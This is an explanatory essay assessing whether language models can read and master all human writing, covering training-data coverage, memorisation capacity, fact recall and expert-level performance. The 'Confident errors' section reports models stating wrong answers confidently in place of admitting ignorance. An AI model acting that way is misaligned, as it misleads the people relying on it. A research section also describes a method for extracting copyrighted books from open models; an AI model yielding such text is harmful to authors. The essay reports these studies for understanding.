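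Seven million is 5.4% of Google's 130 million, but the real share of books is probably lower because the downloads contained many duplicates. According to the court, Anthropic had a total of 22 copies of six of the authors' books. If that were typical, seven million copies would be about 1.9 million different works. It may not be typical, since these are recent American books from commercial publishers, which pirates are more likely to copy repeatedly. The order gives no exact number for the printed books, and some were the same as the downloaded ones. Each additional million different books would add about 0.8 percentage points to the share.

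These figures cover what Anthropic owned. Its engineers chose subsets for training that they thought would improve the model, and two of its models each used only a fraction of the books it had scanned from print. The company resisted putting on record which books it used, and it withdrew a spreadsheet on the make-up of its training data it had already given to the authors' lawyers. So even for the developer with the best-documented library, the share of all books that a model has been trained on is unknown, though it is very likely below 10%.

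### What developers leave out

Most web text never reaches a model because developers don't want it. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers used standard filters to cut raw Common Crawl data to 20% of its original size, then got the best results by discarding half of what was left. Using the rest seemed to have no benefit over repeating the best 10%. A developer who wants a good model therefore has little reason to train it on everything, even with more computing power, which is a problem for the 1999 forecast.

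Filters also make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. Islam and Zaman cite an audit of C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, which found that filtering had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities.

Other text is off limits to crawlers, the software that collects web pages. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to avoid some or all of their pages, and many newspapers and journals put articles behind a paywall. It is hard to find out how much text developers lose to these restrictions or whether they comply with them. Only one of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit included enough information about its crawler and how site owners could opt out.

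Copyright is less of a barrier than it was, at least in one American court. The judge in the Anthropic case ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. Scanning books the company had bought was also fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Under this ruling, a developer that wants to read every book has to buy or borrow them. That won't work for the rarest ones. Google's count includes books that survive in one or two copies, such as a master's thesis in a university library, and no librarian would let the only copy be cut from its binding for scanning.

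Languages with little text online are another gap. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, which is a lot for a language model, but people speak roughly 7,000 languages. Many of these have little written literature. What exists is often in print or manuscript, and a model can't be trained on it until someone scans it and software can recognise the script.

Archives of parish registers, court files, company ledgers and personal letters fill a huge amount of shelf space, and no one knows how many tokens they contain. Other writing has been lost, and if "everything humans have written" includes it, no machine will ever read it all. Estimates collected by Villalobos and colleagues suggest that between 2% and 16% of web links stop working each year. Some of those pages move to a new address, but others disappear for good.

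### Looking things up

A model can also use text it never trained on. When someone asks a question, software can query a search engine, fetch some of the pages it finds and add their text to the question before the model answers. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next conversation starts without the pages unless the software saves them and supplies them again.

Lookup is closer to the Internet access in Kurzweil's 2005 book than to his 1999 claim about reading. Google's index holds perhaps fifteen times as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on, and lookup can also find pages written after the training ended. But it can't reach unscanned books and archives, and paywalls and site owners' restrictions can block it.

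A model can take in only a little human writing at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can work with up to a million tokens at a time, about four of Harvard's volumes. Many copies of a model answering questions for millions of people would read far more in total, and Kurzweil's plural "computers" might allow counting that total. No developer appears to publish how many different pages its models have opened.

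## What language models retain and can use

A language model can train on a book and retain almost none of it. When asked about the book, it may fail to recall what it did retain, and even if it answers correctly, it may be unable to do anything useful with the answer. A machine would have to overcome all of these problems to master human writing.

### How much fits in a model

Everything a model learns in training has to fit in its parameters. Developers typically store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but only some of those bits hold information about particular text. To measure how many, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models (100,000 to 20 million parameters) on strings of random tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Random strings have no grammar and state no facts, so a model can only predict them by memorising them.

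The researchers built each string from 64 tokens, picking every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits of information (2¹¹ = 2,048) and a whole string carries 704. A model that has memorised nothing can only guess, so all 11 bits of the next token are missing. If it gives the correct token a probability of one half, only one bit is missing, so it must be storing the other ten:

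11 − (−log₂ 0.5) = 11 − 1 = 10 bits

Morris and colleagues added up the bits stored from all the strings, then repeated the experiment with more and more strings. The total rose to a ceiling roughly proportional to the size of the model, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Switching to 32-bit parameters raised the average only slightly, from 3.51 bits per parameter to 3.83.

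Other methods give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) put the capacity at 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, for facts that a model met 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for small models that had to memorise random labels. The figure clearly depends on the set-up, and applying any of them to a model many thousands of times larger is a leap. With the most generous of the three, a model with a trillion parameters could hold:

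1 trillion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 450 gigabytes

A corpus of 33 trillion tokens, the size DeepSeek used, takes up about 132,000 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token, which is 293 times what the model can store. Even if the model compressed the text to a tenth of its size, it would have room for only about 1/29 of it. A model this size therefore can't contain a word-for-word copy of all its training text.

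A model could master what it has read without memorising it, as a professor of Russian literature can master *War and Peace* without knowing it by heart. Storing a fact also takes much less space than storing every sentence that states it. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

Having more training data than a model can memorise may even be useful. When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to web text, their models memorised individual passages when the dataset was small. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting text it had never seen. With the largest datasets, the models were hardly more likely to reproduce a passage they had trained on than one they hadn't.

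### Getting books back out

Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates from their text. Developers never catch every duplicate, and a famous book also turns up in pirated copies, quotations and fan sites. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for whole books in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta and others used for training. They chose half at random and the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

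For each book, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book, and counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model has to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average across all 50 tokens. In books published after the models' training, the only passages that met it were copyright notices and popular quotations.

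Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 memorised the most. About 0.6% of random passages from Books3 could be extracted from it, but the share varied widely by book. The extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist*, 12.5% of *Beloved* and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. For most of the 200 books, the share was under 2%.

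Cooper and colleagues then tried to generate the whole of *Harry Potter* in one run. They gave the model "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first line, and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. They had to supply the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

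The percentages are minimums, since coverage of *Beloved* rose to nearly 80% when the prompt was 800 tokens long instead of 50. The percentages also vary a lot between developers. Models of about the same size from DeepSeek and Alibaba yielded only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Reciting a book is weak evidence of mastering it, since a person can recite a poem in a language they don't speak.

### Recalling facts

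Answering questions is a better test of whether a model has learned what a text says. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) that success depends heavily on how often a fact comes up in training. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

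Language models do worse on questions about rare facts because fewer training documents cover those facts, not because the questions are harder. People who answered one of the question sets with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which meant deleting about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

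Researchers estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rarest facts through size alone. They extrapolated from models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, about a hundredth of what developers use now. Recent models do much better, at least on facts from Wikipedia.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as stored if a model could fill it in when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. Then they asked four questions about the fact without the passage, two of them in reverse. In one of their examples, Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so a model should be able to name the club when given the band, and the band when given the club.

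GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The models did worse on the reversed questions, although they could pick the right answer from a list just as well. In 2005, Kurzweil opened his section on strong AI with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that someone who understands a thing in only one way doesn't really understand it. A model that can name the club when given the band, but can't name the band when given the club, has a small-scale version of this problem.

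Wikipedia is an easy case because developers deliberately include it in training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests much more obscure knowledge, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers. The bottom tier includes computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. To get credit, a model has to name the person's subfield and something real connected with their work, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't do this reliably.

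Across 93 downloadable models, Li found that scores rose steadily with size, but newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size. That makes sense if obscure facts take up space in a model. A model can't work out the year a club was founded from general knowledge, so it has to store it. Li's method somewhat exaggerates the effect of size because it excluded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, but this doesn't obviously explain the lack of progress over time.

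Li and Calderon's group seem to disagree about whether storage or recall is the bottleneck, but they tested different facts. A current model has probably stored most of what is in Wikipedia but sometimes can't recall it. It probably never stored facts that only a handful of people have written about, and most books, papers and letters are full of these.

### Confident errors

Models often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. With web browsing turned off, GPT-5 got 55% right and 40% wrong even when it could reason first, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. It declined to answer only about 5%. OpenAI's earlier o3 model got 54% right and 46% wrong, and hardly ever declined. A few of these errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which *SimpleQA Verified*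 (2025) corrected.

The research firm Artificial Analysis built a harder test of this, also without search, which it introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model does better by admitting ignorance than by guessing wrong. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. GPT-5's was 81%, but this is the share of the questions it failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It got 39% right, so the share of all questions it got wrong was:

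(100% − 39%) × 0.81 ≈ 49%

The table's figures for the 2025 models come from this calculation. Those for newer models are the percentage correct minus the index, using data from the April 2026 and latest versions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
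| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | latest, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

The best score for accuracy has risen by 29 percentage points in about a year, but when Fable 5.1 doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer about two times in three instead of declining. Developers can make a model decline more often, but it then gives fewer right answers too. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, but its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while it was unsure.

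These errors count against mastery more than gaps in knowledge do. A model may describe a paper that doesn't exist, whereas an expert who hasn't read a paper will usually say so.

Search helps a great deal. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a model was given a relevant document, its accuracy depended much less on how often the fact had appeared in training, although their search systems did slightly worse on rare facts. Scholars look things up too, so it would be harsh to forbid models from searching. Still, a model has to search when it needs to, and its confidence isn't always a good guide to when that is.

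### Passing for an expert

The Feigenbaum test, in which a machine has to pass for a leading scientist, requires more than recall. The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. The judge in each field is a member of the US National Academy and can set problems and ask for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The computer passes if the judge can't pick out the scientist more often than would be expected by chance.

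Kurzweil wasn't sure that this was harder than passing for an ordinary person. He pointed out that early AI systems proved theorems and diagnosed illnesses long before any machine could talk like a child. He expected some disciplines to take longer than others.

Nobody appears to have held a Feigenbaum test, but mathematics looks like one of the first disciplines in which a model could pass one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The open problems are better evidence than the score, because a model might do well on an exam if its corpus contained something close to the answers, but it couldn't have copied a proof of an open problem unless specialists had overlooked an existing one. To prove something new, a model has to combine definitions,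 partial results and techniques from existing papers in a way that none of those papers did, which is very close to correctly applying what it has read to a new problem.

It is hard to say how much of this ability comes from reading. OpenAI credits its work on pre-training (the reading stage), reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because it has plenty of problems that software can check.

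Li cites research showing that the amount of skill developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months, so a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests. Recall of obscure facts showed no such improvement, so models have become much better at using knowledge without storing more of it for their size. Better training methods and more practice probably explain much of that, though better-chosen text may have helped too. Computation while answering also matters, since the models in Calderon's experiment recovered facts by reasoning, without further reading. But a model must have read some mathematics before it can practise it.

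### Professional work

Models do less well when a task has many parts and all of them have to be right. On a benchmark of legal tasks, Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the grading criteria on average but met every criterion on only 16.91% of tasks, according to a Hacker News reader's list of results from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

These numbers are compatible because small failures add up. If a task had 21 criteria and the model had a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all would be:

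0.92²¹ ≈ 0.17

Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the typical task would have more than 21 criteria. Either way, a lawyer would have to check nearly all of the model's work, because about five tasks in six contained at least one failure and the score doesn't identify the failures. Some of the criteria may be minor. The current figure may also be higher, because Anthropic has released newer models since June. The same reader's list includes a biology benchmark with scores of 83.9% on problems that people could solve and 46.1% on those that people found difficult. Kurzweil expected roughly this unevenness when he said that passing in every discipline would take longer.

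### Whether this is mastery

A fair argument for calling this mastery is that no human would meet a stricter standard. Scholars forget most of what they read, misremember some of the rest and look things up. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon's group tested, and GPT-6 Astra can do research-level mathematics. With search, a current model can recall and apply the main ideas of far more fields than any person could learn in a lifetime. Some of the skill comes from practice, but that shouldn't matter, because mathematicians also learn their subject partly through practice.

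The word "everything" is a problem for the forecast because most of what people have written is more like *Sandman Slim*, or a paper with 20 citations, than like *Harry Potter*. Models store little of this material, and when someone asks about it they often make up an answer. Their success in mathematics doesn't show that they could master obscure writing, because much of that success probably comes from practice on problems that software can check. There is no comparable way to practise interpreting a parish register or a little-known novel.
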